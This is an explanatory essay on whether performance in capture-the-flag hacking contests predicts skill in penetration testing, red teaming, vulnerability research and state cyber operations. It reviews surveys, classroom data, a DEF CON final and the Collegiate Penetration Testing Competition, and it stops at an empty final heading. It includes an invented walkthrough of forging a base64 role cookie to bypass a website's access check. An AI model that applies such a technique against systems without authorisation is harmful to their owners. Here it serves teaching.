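# Whether human capture-the-flag performance predicts professional offensive security skill

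## What hacking competitions test and what offensive security work involves

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest. Organisers build computer systems with deliberate weaknesses, hide a secret string called a flag behind each weakness, and award points to whoever retrieves it. Enthusiasts started the format at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 1996. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues, 2020) reports that the calendar site CTFtime listed 35 events in 2012 and 198 in 2019.

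Offensive security means attacking computer systems, either with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does, or for a state that wants access to an adversary's networks. Contests look like a cheap way to recruit people for this work. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) names the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook among the organisations that run contests to identify and recruit talent. Employers want to know whether someone who places highly would be a good hire, and governments want to know whether a country with many contest winners also has many capable attackers. Readers of AI test results face a similar question, because developers score their models on contest puzzles. *Cybench* (2024), one such test, takes 40 tasks from four competitions.

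### Flags, formats and points

Most contests are Jeopardy-style, meaning that players solve separate puzzles for points and no opponent is defending. About 86% of the events on CTFtime between 2012 and October 2020 took this form. A puzzle consists of a file to download, a server to attack, or both, and usually belongs to one of a few categories. Web puzzles involve a flawed website. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", means feeding a running program input that makes it reveal the flag or let the attacker run commands, often by overflowing a region of memory. In reverse engineering, the player works out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Cryptography puzzles contain a badly designed or badly used cipher, and forensics puzzles hide the flag in a disk image, a damaged file or a recording of network traffic.

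The mix of challenges varies with the event. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that harder contests lean towards web, pwn and reverse engineering, which copy real attacks, while beginners' contests have more room for riddles and games, so two people with "CTF experience" on their CVs may have practised different skills.

In an attack-defence contest, each team defends its own services while attacking those of the others. The teams typically start with identical networks. They must find vulnerabilities, patch them in their own services and exploit them in other teams' services. They must also keep their own services running, because a team that switches off a vulnerable service stops earning points for it. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider this a practical model of real security work. They call Jeopardy contests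 "more gamified and less representative of realistic security skillsets", but add that organisers can largely fix this by choosing suitable puzzles. ENISA recommends attack-defence for training professionals. It is also harder to set up and riskier to run than Jeopardy contests, and it made up only 12% of the CTFtime events.

A single challenge can be small, as in this invented example. A web puzzle called Bakery consists of a link and the line "only the baker may read the recipe". The player opens the site, registers as a customer and finds a recipe page that refuses entry. The site must store something that marks each visitor as a baker or a customer, so the player opens the browser's developer tools and looks at the cookie, a piece of text that the site saves in the browser and reads on every visit. It contains `cm9sZT1jdXN0b21lcg==`. The two equals signs at the end suggest base64, a common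 way of writing data in plain characters that keeps nothing secret, and a free decoder turns the string into `role=customer`. The site has no other check on who the visitor is, so the player encodes `role=baker` as `cm9sZT1iYWtlcg==`, pastes it over the old cookie and reloads the page. The recipe appears with `flag{never_trust_a_cookie}` beneath it. The player submits the flag, and the scoring server matches it against the stored answer and awards the team 100 points.

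A professional could come across the same flaw in a client's online shop. But the player knew from the start that a flaw existed and that somebody could find it within the time allowed, and learned from the flag that the search was over. A professional would have none of this information, and would also have to avoid damaging real orders and explain to the baker how to repair the site.

Some organisers fix a puzzle's value in advance according to how hard they think it is. Many lower the value as more teams solve it, so that rare solutions earn the most points, and some award a bonus to the first team to finish. A contest score therefore depends partly on what the other entrants could not solve and partly on speed. In the 2019 edition of picoCTF, a two-week contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for school students, 18,201 teams solved at least one of the 124 puzzles. Thirteen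 teams solved them all and were ranked by speed alone.

Rank also usually belongs to a team. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed members of the top five picoCTF teams and found that the teams had split the work by specialty. A team's rank therefore doesn't show what each member can do, and someone who broke every cipher for a winning team may never have attempted a web puzzle.

### Four jobs

A penetration tester carries out an authorised, scoped search for weaknesses in a client's systems and reports the results in writing. *Penetration Testers*, an entry in the US government's O*NET OnLine database of occupations, rates the importance of the job's tasks on a scale of 100. Documenting the findings scores 96, finding weaknesses 94, and writing reports that recommend fixes 90. Trying to get into networks, web applications or computers, the part that resembles a contest, scores 84. These gaps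 are too small to mean much, but the ratings show that writing is an important part of the job. Nine in ten of the people surveyed face strict deadlines at least weekly. A good test gives the client an accurate account of what is wrong, puts the problems in a sensible order for repair, and leaves the systems working. A tester who finds one spectacular hole but misses ten ordinary ones could win a contest but would serve a client poorly.

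A red team imitates a real attacker against an organisation whose defenders are trying to detect it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out rules for such tests at banks and other financial firms in Europe. In the framework, a "flag" is an objective that a small group inside the firm sets for each of the live systems in scope, such as compromising the integrity of its data. Gathering intelligence on the firm and its likely attackers takes four to six weeks, planning the attack takes two or three more, and the active phase lasts at least twelve. During the active phase, the testers may deceive staff as well as exploit software. They must keep the test secret from the defenders, log everything they do, brief their contacts at least weekly and minimise the risk of disruption. Afterwards they remove their backdoors.

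The red team's stated goal in those twelve weeks is to reach the flags, but it can miss one and still do its job. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the rest of the exercise can go ahead. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on reports requires an account of both failed and successful attack paths and of the techniques the team used to stay hidden, since the client is paying to learn what its defenders can see.

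Vulnerability research means finding previously unknown flaws in real software and showing that an attacker could exploit them. Interrupt Labs' *What is Vulnerability Research?*, an employer's description of the work, says that researchers first take the target apart to learn how it works, then look for ways to make it do something it shouldn't. This is close to what a pwn or reverse-engineering puzzle requires, and the main difference is that researchers have no guarantee that there is anything to find. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, told the magazine ;login: (2020) that fifteen years earlier a few hours of simple fuzzing (bombarding a program with malformed input) on one machine commonly turned up a security bug, and that it had since become harder to find one by either fuzzing or reading code.

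Success in this job is unusually easy to see from outside. Hawkes (2019) wrote in *Project Zero* that the team had produced more than 1,500 vulnerability reports in its first five years. Silvanovich and Hawkes mention a public portfolio of vulnerability research and exploit development as a way for candidates to get noticed. For beginners, Silvanovich puts strong coding skills first. Part of the work is now building and directing automatic tools. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared two of Google's tools, an AI system and a fuzzer, on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37.

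An operator breaks into a target's network and works inside it for a state or a contractor. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyberspace Operator*, the US Defense Department's list of what the role requires, includes exploiting vulnerabilities and extracting passwords. Much of the rest concerns conduct: minimising the risk of detection, keeping access to a target over time, knowing when to suspend or abort an operation, recording what happened, and reporting one's own mistakes to superiors. Several of these are part of operational security, the habits that keep an attacker from being detected or identified. An operator succeeds by obtaining the information or effect a commander asked for, preferably without the target noticing.

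Armed services divide this work among different people. The US Navy's *Cyber Warfare Technician (CWT)* (2025), an occupational standard for enlisted sailors, lists the operator and the specialist in reverse engineering and vulnerability research as separate jobs. Planners, among others, recommend the targets. The same document matches the operator to the civilian job of penetration tester and the vulnerability specialist to that of research scientist. My Next Move's *Penetration Testers*, a US careers page, also lists the Navy's "Interactive On-Net Operator" under penetration testing. A finding about "penetration testers" in American employment data may therefore cover people whose daily work has little in common.

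The table compares the tasks of the four jobs with what contests test. Its entries are judgements based on the job descriptions and contest rules above, not survey results.

| Task | Do contests exercise it? | Penetration tester | Red teamer | Vulnerability researcher | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in unfamiliar software | Yes, a planted one | Core | Core | Core | Some |
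| Writing an exploit | Yes | Some | Some | Core | Some |
| Reverse engineering | Yes | Rare | Some | Core | Some |
| Breaking weak cryptography | Yes, often | Rare | Rare | Some | Rare |
| Moving between machines in a network | Seldom | Some | Core | Rare | Core |
| Settling the scope or legal authority, and keeping to it | Hardly; the rules fix it | Core | Core | Some | Core |
| Not breaking production systems | Only a team's own, in attack-defence | Core | Core | Rare | Some |
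| Deceiving people | Seldom | Some | Core | Rare | Some |
| Stealth | Hardly | Rare | Core | Rare | Core |
| Persistence (keeping access for weeks) | No; for hours in attack-defence | Rare | Core | Rare | Core |
| Reporting | No; write-ups are voluntary | Core | Core | Core | Core |
| Choosing a target worth attacking | No | Some | Some | Core | Some; planners share it |

Capture-the-flag competitions overlap most with the work of vulnerability researchers and much less with that of red teamers and operators, whose hardest work begins after the break-in. Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) state in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* that a challenge ends when the player captures the flag, that the player need not maintain access, and that the puzzles normally exclude human factors such as tricking an employee.

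### What 15,963 published solutions contain

Contest players often publish their solutions, called write-ups, which can be used to check the left-hand side of the table. Švábenský and colleagues downloaded 15,963 write-ups from CTFtime and the code-sharing site GitHub, covering events from 2012 to October 2020. They drew up 1,623 keywords from a standard university curriculum that divides cybersecurity into eight areas, and used a script to count the keywords in each write-up. Because longer write-ups tend to contain more keywords, they divided each count by the write-up's total keyword count, then averaged the results across all write-ups.

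| Curriculum area | Examples of what it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Cryptography, forensics | 27.6% |
| Connection security | Network services and attacks on them | 19.7% |
| System security | Access control, penetration testing | 12.7% |
| Software security | Secure programming, testing | 10.0% |
| Organisational security | Risk management, incident handling | 9.9% |
| Component security | Design and reverse engineering of parts | 8.9% |
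| Human security | Social engineering, awareness, identity | 8.2% |
| Societal security | Cybercrime, law, policy | 3.0% |

Cryptography accounts for 14.9%, more than any other topic and about twice the share of the topic that includes penetration testing (7.0%). That weighting is odd for anyone hiring penetration testers, who seldom break ciphers at work. Physical interfaces and connectors did not appear at all, and cyber law was among the rarest topics. The figure for human security overstates how well the contests cover that area, since nearly half of it comes from identity management, which is largely authentication. The study concludes that the format does not address phishing, although phishing is the most common way malware gets in. It also cites a survey of 44 professionals at two hacker conferences, who put interpersonal communication among the priorities for security jobs, along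 with networks, vulnerabilities and programming.

The method is crude, and the small percentages should be treated with some caution. Only 54% of the write-ups contained any keyword. The ten most frequent matches include "log" and "class", which programmers often use in contexts unrelated to security. The researchers checked 80 write-ups by hand and found no false positives, but they checked only that the words were present, not what they meant. Popular puzzles can also attract many write-ups each, so the shares describe what players wrote about and only roughly what organisers set. Only 84 write-ups came from attack-defence events. In those, network topics rose to a third of the total and social engineering reached 5.7%, but the sample is too small to give much support to the social engineering figure.

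None of this changes the overall pattern that technical topics dominate. But a tally of topics doesn't measure how people do the work, so a ten-minute puzzle about network traffic and a three-month covert intrusion would both count as connection security.

### Three claims about contests, and how to test the second

People who praise contests tend to conflate three claims: that contests teach usable skill, that contest rank predicts job performance, and that nobody can do the job without the skill contests reward. Each could be true without the others. A contest might teach every entrant something useful but rank them by speed, which the job may not need. A contest might also teach nothing and still predict job performance well by revealing talent entrants already had. And reverse engineering might be indispensable to a vulnerability researcher even if, among people who already do it well,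 placing a hundred spots higher in a contest makes no difference to job performance.

The published case for hacking competitions is strongest for teaching. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a literature review on contests in schools, reports that many high-school players of picoCTF learned to forge web cookies, the trick in the Bakery example, and that some managed attacks normally taught at university. The review also says that such skills transfer to professional settings, but evidence for that would have to come from the workplace, because solving harder puzzles is evidence only of learning.

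It is easy to go from saying that contests teach skills to assuming that they also measure them. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists staff training and skill evaluation together as uses of contests. *Cybench* calls contests well-established tools to "teach and measure cybersecurity skills" and cites the keyword study by Švábenský and colleagues. That study supports the claim that contests cover a broad range of topics, but it did not measure anyone's skill.

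Testing the third claim requires a different kind of evidence, the histories of people who are already good at the job. A few excellent operators or researchers who never competed, or who competed and did badly, would refute it. They would not refute the second claim, because a forecast can be useful on average and still be wrong about many individuals.

Predictive validity is the right measure for the second claim. It is how well a score obtained now forecasts later job performance, usually given as a correlation from -1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the score has no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means it ranks people perfectly. Real selection tests fall in between, where correlations are hard to interpret without an example.

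Suppose that half of all applicants would do well in a job, so an employer who picks at random gets a good performer 50% of the time. Suppose also that a test correlates 0.33 with performance, and that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each forms a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear. People in the top tenth on the test score about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average, so their average performance is 0.33 times that, or roughly 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. Allowing for the wide variation among individuals, about 73% of the top tenth would do well.

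How useful the test is depends on how selective the employer can be. Hiring only from the top tenth of scorers on this single test cuts the chance of a bad hire from one in two to about one in four. But the test accounts for only 11% of the variation in performance (0.33 squared), and by symmetry 27% of the bottom tenth would also have done well. An employer with many posts to fill gains less, because hiring the whole top half of applicants raises the success rate only from 50% to 61%.

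To measure how well contest results predict job performance, a researcher would need applicants' contest results and ratings of their work a year or two later. Ideally the employer would have hired without looking at the results, because a correlation among people who all passed the same filter is distorted, a problem known as range restriction. The researcher would also have to repeat the study for each job. A contest may work as a rough work-sample test, in which a candidate does a piece of the actual job, for a vulnerability researcher, but it omits most of what a red teamer does in twelve weeks. Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind for CTF rank.

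## Studies that followed competitors, students and military trainees

Several research groups have collected contest scores, but they used measures that were easier to get than later ratings of people's work, such as entrants' job satisfaction, a course mark, or the final standings of the same contest. None of these is a measure of job performance, but they give some idea of what a contest score could predict.

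### Former entrants who now work in security

The study closest to the workplace is a 2016 survey of people who had entered CSAW, New York University's hacking contest, which draws more than 10,000 entrants a year. In *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, Wee, Bashir and Memon analyse answers from 195 of them. Their average age was 24, about one in six had reached the final, and 88 had jobs in cybersecurity. Only people with such jobs answered the questions about work.

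Those questions covered how well people felt they fitted their employer and how satisfied they were with their job, which they reported by responding to descriptions such as "enjoyable" or "disagreeable". The paper treats the two together as "career success". Neither is a measure of job performance, since a tester can be happy in the job and share the firm's values but still miss many vulnerabilities in a client's network. To connect confidence with performance, the researchers cite an older meta-analysis of work in general, in which people who believed in their own abilities tended to perform better.

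Confidence was the survey's main variable. Respondents rated how sure they were that they could do each of 20 security tasks. These ratings correlated 0.24 with self-reported contest scores, 0.32 with job satisfaction and 0.37 with perceived fit. The correlations are modest, and with only 88 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for job satisfaction runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.50. A general questionnaire about self-belief, which didn't mention security, correlated about as strongly with both job satisfaction and perceived fit. The security ratings may therefore correlate with these two outcomes largely because self-assured people tend to be content at work.

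The links between contest score and confidence, and between confidence and doing well in a job, don't establish that high scorers do well in their jobs. With a correlation of 0.24 between contest score and confidence, and 0.32 between confidence and satisfaction, the correlation between score and satisfaction could be anywhere from about -0.84 to almost 1. If confidence were the only thing connecting score and satisfaction, their correlation would be the product of the two figures, about 0.08, which is close to zero. The survey covered both contest scores and jobs, so the researchers could have calculated the actual correlation, but the paper doesn't report it.

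The data have other weaknesses, some of which Wee and colleagues acknowledge. People who had disliked the contest were less likely to reply. Every answer came from a single questionnaire, so nobody can tell whether confidence came before or after success. "Cybersecurity jobs" could mean anything from running a firewall to writing exploits, and the 20 tasks are just as mixed, including both backing up data and developing proof-of-concept attacks, so even a strong result would have provided little evidence about offensive work in particular.

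The survey is more useful on recruitment. Finalists were slightly more likely than others to say that the contest had been a major factor in their career decisions (a correlation of 0.20). First-time entrants cared more about learning about careers than people on their third or later contest did (3.81 versus 3.17 on a five-point scale). An earlier survey of 588 past entrants by the same group found that the more confident ones were more likely to say they would go into cybersecurity. These findings concern interest in the field rather than future skill, but they could help an employer decide whether to put a stall at a contest.

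### Flags compared with written work

An introductory security course at the University of Birmingham, in the UK, offers a better measure of ability, though only for students. *An Offline Capture The Flag-Style Virtual Machine* (Chothia and Novakovic, 2015) describes how each student received a simulated computer with planted weaknesses. In one exercise, students had to find and break into a black market hidden in an online furniture shop. A server automatically checked every flag they recovered.

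The students also had to explain in writing how they had found each flag and, where appropriate, why the flaw worked and how to fix it. This is similar to what a penetration tester writes for a client. Staff marked the written answers and used the flags only to check that students had done what they described. The researchers could therefore compare the number of flags, weighted for difficulty, with the staff's marks for the written work. The table gives the correlations for three runs of the course.

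| Students | Spring 2014 | Autumn 2014 | Spring 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Marks below 70 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Marks of 70 or above | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

The figures in the top row are very large for a selection test, but some of the agreement comes from overlap between the flags and the written answers. The answers described the same attacks that produced the flags, so a student who never broke in had little to write about. Any solution that worked also earned about a third of the marks.

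The bottom row, which covers students with marks of 70 or above (the highest grade), matters more for hiring. Among these students, flags were a much poorer guide to the quality of the written work. Part of the drop is range restriction. For example, if flags and marks correlate 0.92 across a whole class, and marks in the top group vary only a quarter as much as in the class, the correlation within the top group would fall to about 0.5, even if the underlying relationship were the same for strong and weak students.

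But there is also evidence of a real difference. Chothia and Novakovic reviewed the written answers and found that everyone who had captured a flag had written a good answer to that question, and that the outstanding answers showed a deeper grasp of the problem. In the exercise on communication protocols, only students who understood the protocols very well could propose adequate repairs, whether or not they had captured the flags. In reverse engineering, weaker students found holes by trial and error, and some of the best answers came from people who had missed flags elsewhere in the exercise. Flags tracked the best students' marks most closely in spring 2015, when the course left out reverse engineering and didn't ask for repairs.

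If the same holds outside the classroom, a contest result is good for separating people who can break into systems from people who can't, but much less good for ranking those who can. Employers who recruit from the top of a scoreboard mostly want that ranking. The Birmingham data can't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The students had two or three weeks for each exercise, worked on topics they had just been taught, and couldn't see how anyone else was doing, so the study tested flags without the speed and rivalry that produce a contest rank. Flags are also easy to copy. One student posted a screenshot of a hard-won flag on Facebook, and a friend submitted it first.

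Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues at The Hague University of Applied Sciences (2022) studied attitudes as well as scores in *Effectiveness of CTF education*. They ran a three-day Jeopardy-style contest for Dutch schools and repeated it with computer science students. Participants used more than 100 accounts, but only 36 people let the researchers use their data, so the researchers abandoned statistical analysis and compared the records one by one.

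They found that a good opinion of such contests "does not directly result in high performance". They measured performance by the puzzles and quiz questions solved in that same contest, so the finding doesn't show how people perform at work. A link between opinion and performance would also have been hard to detect, because almost everyone who answered the question was positive, leaving few others to compare them with.

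Players' descriptions of their own experience did not always match their results. One self-described beginner did as well as "average" players, some average players beat "experienced" ones, and two people who said it was their first contest solved many of the tasks. This fits the weak link between confidence and score in the CSAW survey, and it suggests that employers should ask for results when a CV mentions contest experience. The evidence is weak, though. Several people may have shared an account, and the organisers deliberately made the tasks easy (one was to install a hacker's operating system), which gave experienced players little chance to stand out.

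Meinsma and colleagues also point out that a player may leave a puzzle unsolved because it was too hard or because they didn't bother with it. Participants solved fewer tasks on the third day than on the first, and the logs can't show which explanation applies. A recruiter looking at a low score can't tell either.

### What wins a DEF CON final

Beginners' contests may not reveal much about elite players. In *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Yam (2016) examined recorded network traffic and scoring data from the 2014 DEF CON final. In this attack-defence contest, 20 teams each defended the same five services, stole strings called tokens from one another and redeemed them for points. Yam calculated how strongly measures of each team's play correlated with its final place.

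Four measures stood out, each correlating with a team's final placement at a strength of 0.71 to 0.73. The teams that finished higher redeemed more tokens, developed their exploits sooner, patched their own services sooner and kept those services running for more of the contest. The correlations for tokens and uptime are less informative because both feed directly into the score. The speed of exploiting and patching comes closer to measuring a skill that vulnerability researchers use, though they rarely use it against the clock.

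Stealth had little relation to how teams placed. The share of stolen tokens that a team sent across the network without effective disguise correlated at only 0.21 with final place, and in a sample of 20 teams, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be chance. Three of the top five teams sent more than 99% of their stolen tokens this way. The winners launched about 310 attacks per round, almost four against each service of each opponent, although one success was enough to take the token.

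Yam had expected skilled teams to be more careful, since their rivals were capturing exploits from the network and reusing them. But hiding an exploit takes effort and gains a team little when it can capture everyone else's, so the teams were playing sensibly under the rules. An operator who behaved the same way inside a foreign ministry's network would be discovered very quickly. Janse van Rensburg and Baker regard attack-defence as a practical model of real security work, and in some respects it is, but this final gave its players almost no reason to practise operational security.

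The thesis also shows how much a team's rank depends on the scoring rules. The team that redeemed the second-highest number of tokens came seventh, while the team that redeemed the fewest came thirteenth of 20. Yam cautions that one event is too small a sample for firm conclusions. All the teams had qualified for the final, so the correlations describe differences among very good teams, and the thesis has no data from after the contest.

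### The studies behind claims of transfer

Happe and Cito (2025) make a stronger claim in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a review of 19 papers on AI hacking tools. They remark in passing that empirical research has shown contests to "support knowledge transfer", meaning that people can apply what they learn in contests to real penetration tests. They cite three publications for this.

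Only one of the three appears to have involved working professionals. Kaplan, Zhang and Cole's teaching paper, *A Capture The Flag (CTF) Platform and Exercises*, presents 20 Jeopardy-style challenges that they wrote for an introductory university class. A 2020 paper by Karagiannis and colleagues is also about teaching and, judging by its title, evaluates open-source contest platforms as e-learning tools.

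In an earlier paper, *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), Happe and Cito interviewed twelve security professionals in Central Europe with an average of nine years' experience. The interviewees commonly played in contests, and they said contest skills were useful at work and vice versa. They also thought a puzzle or its write-up was an efficient way to learn about a particular kind of vulnerability. Specialists in industrial control systems, however, found contests introductory and shallow.

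This is evidence about real work from people who know the job, but it is their opinion of their own learning, and the interviewers had no measure of how well any of them performed. The interviewers also looked for participants partly among contest finalists, which favours people who enjoyed contests and stayed in the profession. Someone who won contests but became a poor penetration tester would probably not have been interviewed.

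The remark that skills transfer both ways between contests and work also complicates future studies. If a survey found that good testers place highly in contests, their jobs might have made them better players. To rule that out, researchers would need contest scores from before the testers were hired.

Later in the 2025 paper, Happe and Cito caution that contests may mirror the whole security field without being a good proxy for penetration testing. They distinguish security researchers, who need reverse engineering and exploit writing, from practitioners such as penetration testers, who more often look for misconfigured systems and exploit known flaws.

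*Beyond the Flag*, the review of school contests, also relies on earlier work for its claim that contest skills transfer to professional settings. The review draws on 25 earlier papers and contains no new data. It supports the claim by quoting a single study, which states that participants can "seamlessly use" new skills in real situations. That study, *Lessons Learned from Using Cyber Range to Teach Cybersecurity* (Lazarov, Schafeitel-Tähtinen and colleagues, 2025), is about teaching at different levels of education. The main performance figure the review takes from it is an average success rate above 70% on contest tasks, a respectable classroom result that measures how students did on the exercises.

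Even the case for learning is less settled than the review suggests. The review treats the effectiveness of contests as established and leaves open how to run them well. Zhang, Votipka and Mazurek (2020), in *HackEd*, reviewed 30 popular online hacking exercises, interviewed the organisers of 14, and described the evidence for their educational value as limited. More studies have appeared since then, but some of the skill gains counted in the review are self-reported. In one series of camps, for example, over 90% of students said they understood cybersecurity better afterwards. In 2018, Votipka and colleagues had also outlined a field study of whether hacking competitions help programmers write safer software, but even a clear result would not have shown whether contests identify good attackers.

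### Military selection

The armed services are better placed than most employers to run the missing study. They take in recruits in groups, put them through the same courses and keep them for years, so researchers could compare capture-the-flag scores from the start of training with supervisors' ratings much later. Military researchers have more often compared aptitude test scores with training grades. The US Air Force's cyber knowledge test and the Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment are the main American tests of this kind.

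Results of that kind are useful for deciding whom to train, but they don't directly show whether contest performance predicts professional skill, for two reasons. First, the outcome is a training grade, which measures whether someone learned what the school taught. It may not reflect whether they will notice that a defender has spotted them, or call off an operation in time. Second, the predictor is an aptitude test, and a high correlation for the test would be no reason to expect one for a contest. Candidates usually sit the test alone, under supervision, with the same questions and time limit, while a contest team can divide up the puzzles, search the web and work through the night.

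The US Army's All-Army CyberStakes and the National Security Agency's Codebreaker Challenge both serve partly to find talent. This shows that the organisers believe in contests, and they may have been pleased with some of the people they found. To know whether scores predicted anything, they would also have to follow entrants who scored badly but were recruited another way.

Yam mentions an account from the US Air Force Academy, where instructors built contests into the curriculum. According to the account, the contests increased cadets' interest in cybersecurity, collaboration and willingness to study independently. An officer who keeps studying may well become a better operator, but these outcomes concern motivation, and the account, as Yam describes it, ends before the cadets' first posting.

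## The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition and what testers say ordinary contests leave out

Students in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition (CPTC) do a short version of a penetration tester's whole job, from bidding for the work to presenting the results. The contest began in 2015 at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). Nobody appears to have tracked its entrants into employment, so it offers evidence only about a simulated job. But it shows where people who can already break into computers go wrong when they have to serve a client, which helps in judging complaints from employers who have hired contest players.

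### How the contest works

Each year, volunteers invent a company and build its network. Past companies include a ride-sharing firm, a bank, a bakery, an airport and a cruise line. Teams of three to six students act as a consulting firm the company has hired. At the start of the season, teams complete the kind of paperwork a supplier submits before winning a contract, and CPTC uses it to pick ten teams per region. For the regional round, the timetable in CPTC Western Regional's *CPTC 2025* (2025) gave teams eight hours on the network and six more to submit a report. Finalists get two full days on a larger network, write a longer report and present it to a panel of executives. According to UC Irvine's *ICS Students Win Global CPTC Cybersecurity Championship* (2026), the winners in January 2026 found 48 vulnerabilities and wrote 120 pages.

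CPTC's *Rules of Engagement* (2022) allow attacks only on systems within an agreed scope. Even scanning a public website risks a penalty or disqualification. Teams may trick the client's employees only if the scope permits it. They also lose points for missing deadlines and for disrupting the client's systems. A prompt incident report that explains what happened, what it affected and how to repair the damage may reduce the penalty.

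Volunteers who play the client's staff keep interrupting the teams' work. *CPTC 2019* (2019), an organiser's account of one final, describes 10 to 20 such characters. Team leaders had to keep them away from busy teammates without offending the important ones. *An uncomprehensive guide to doing well in CPTC*, by a member of the team that came third in January 2026, lists some of the requests. One manager was meeting the chief executive in 15 minutes and wanted to know the most important problem. An "intern" offered $2,000 for hacking a video game company. Email requests usually take up about half of one team member's time.

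The official rules don't give the share of points for each part. The competitor puts technical work at only 30–40% of the score and says most of the rest depends on behaving professionally and explaining what each flaw means for the company. In CPTC's *2021 Finals Review*, the organiser who ran the scoring for the January 2022 final describes giving extra weight to the presentation and to dealings with the client. The organisers first tested the scheme on imaginary teams to make sure that balanced teams would outscore those that excelled in only one area.

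By a rough estimate from these proportions, a Jeopardy score would correlate about 0.47 with a CPTC total. This assumes that the Jeopardy score perfectly measures the technical part, worth 35% of the points, and is unrelated to the other 65%. It also assumes that scores in each part vary in proportion to its weight. The correlation would be higher if good hackers also tended to be good with clients. However, CPTC's technical work differs from that of a Jeopardy contest, which would reduce the correlation. The competitor counts at least five easy findings in CPTC, such as a password left in a web page's code, for each advanced one.

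| | Jeopardy-style CTF | CPTC |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Separate puzzles | One company's network |
| Aim | Retrieve each flag | Find as many weaknesses as possible and recommend repairs |
| Sign that the search is over | The server accepts the flag | None; time runs out |
| Limits on attacks | Leave the contest's own servers and other players alone | Stay within the client's written scope |
| Breaking a system | May annoy other players | Costs points, especially if the team denies it |
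| Interruptions | None | Emails and visits from the client's staff |
| Writing and speaking | Voluntary write-ups | A report of about 100 pages and a ten-minute presentation at the finals |
| Scoring | Automatic, usually with a live scoreboard | Volunteers grade the work, with no running score |
| Hiding from defenders | Hardly ever matters | Seldom matters |

Human graders make the CPTC more realistic but its scores less certain. They have about 14 hours to grade between the last report and the awards. They first grade independently, but no published figure shows how closely they agree.

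### Ten teams in a fictional bank

In *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (2022), Meyers, Almassari and colleagues at RIT used team reports and more than four billion log entries to reconstruct what ten teams did in the November 2019 final. The teams had three hours on Friday evening and ten on Saturday to test 28 machines belonging to the client, DinoBank.

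For each flaw in a report, the researchers searched the logs for the commands and connections that the team described, then put them in order. They took the team's first step towards the flaw, after its general scan of the network, as the time of discovery, and the final step as the end of the attack. One team, for example, logged into a database with the default username a little over two hours into the contest and was running its own code on the server five minutes later. The researchers sorted the flaws by type of weakness and labelled each step with the attacker's purpose, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

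The reports contained 98 discoveries of 37 different flaws, and the logs were complete enough to time 45 of them. Teams began by scanning for machines and services and saving what they found. Then they tried to move from one machine to another and prepared their attacks. All ten teams found the database with the default login and a file server that let in anonymous visitors. Of the timed discoveries, 21 came on Friday evening, 22 in the first three hours of Saturday, and only two in the last seven hours. Teams may have already found the easy flaws by then, or they may have been busy exploiting what they had and answering the client.

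Meyers and colleagues also compared types of flaw. Teams took 11 minutes on average to exploit flaws such as insecure default settings and leaked information, and more than four and a half hours to exploit flaws in access control. The second figure may be misleading, because the researchers measured clock time and nobody could use the network for eleven hours overnight. The average times to discovery, 517 and 596 minutes, must include that night, because nearly all the timed discoveries came within the first six hours of access.

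The flaws the teams missed are more informative for a client. Although all ten selected teams were trying to find everything, the most successful reported only 18 of the 37 flaws they found together, and the least successful reported four. Sixteen flaws appeared in only one team's report, and the researchers did not know how many other flaws the organisers had planted. The teams had only thirteen hours, while real tests usually take weeks. Still, the DinoBank final suggests that gaps in a contest player's first client report may have causes other than hunting for flags.

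The study doesn't relate flaws found to final placing, so it can't show how much thoroughness raised a team's score. It also doesn't cover some of the hardest parts of a red teamer's or operator's work, because the organisers gave the teams network access at the start, forbade them to take data out, and did not require them to avoid detection.

Interviews cover some of what the logs leave out. For *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*, Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues interviewed 18 teams from the 2018 and 2019 finals, each as a group. They compared the answers with six criteria from industry guidance: methods, information gathering, creating attacks, the number of findings, the quality of findings, and reporting. They did not check whether any team had followed a published standard. All 18 teams mentioned methods, information gathering and the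 quality of findings, 16 mentioned reporting, and 12 mentioned the number of findings. The researchers found nothing on creating attacks and suggest they may not have asked the right questions.

In the industry's guidance, a high-quality finding is one that poses a severe risk to the client, but the students seem to have meant one that led to further access, judging by most of their examples. An administrator's password is valuable in both senses, but a flaw that only leaks customers' records matters a great deal to the client and much less to someone trying to get deeper into the network. So even without flags, many teams judged their findings partly as attackers would.

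The teams admitted several weaknesses. One had practised on single machines and felt underprepared for a network, where access to one computer can lead to others. Another wished it knew Windows as well as Linux. A third spent far too long trying to gain full control of one server before deciding that it was the wrong route. Some had trouble finding their own screenshots when writing the report. But one team's turning point came from writing an exploit, a skill that ordinary contests reward. Its members had not thought they could write it, and it gave them the highest privileges on the network and a way into most of its machines.

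### Universities, teams and individuals

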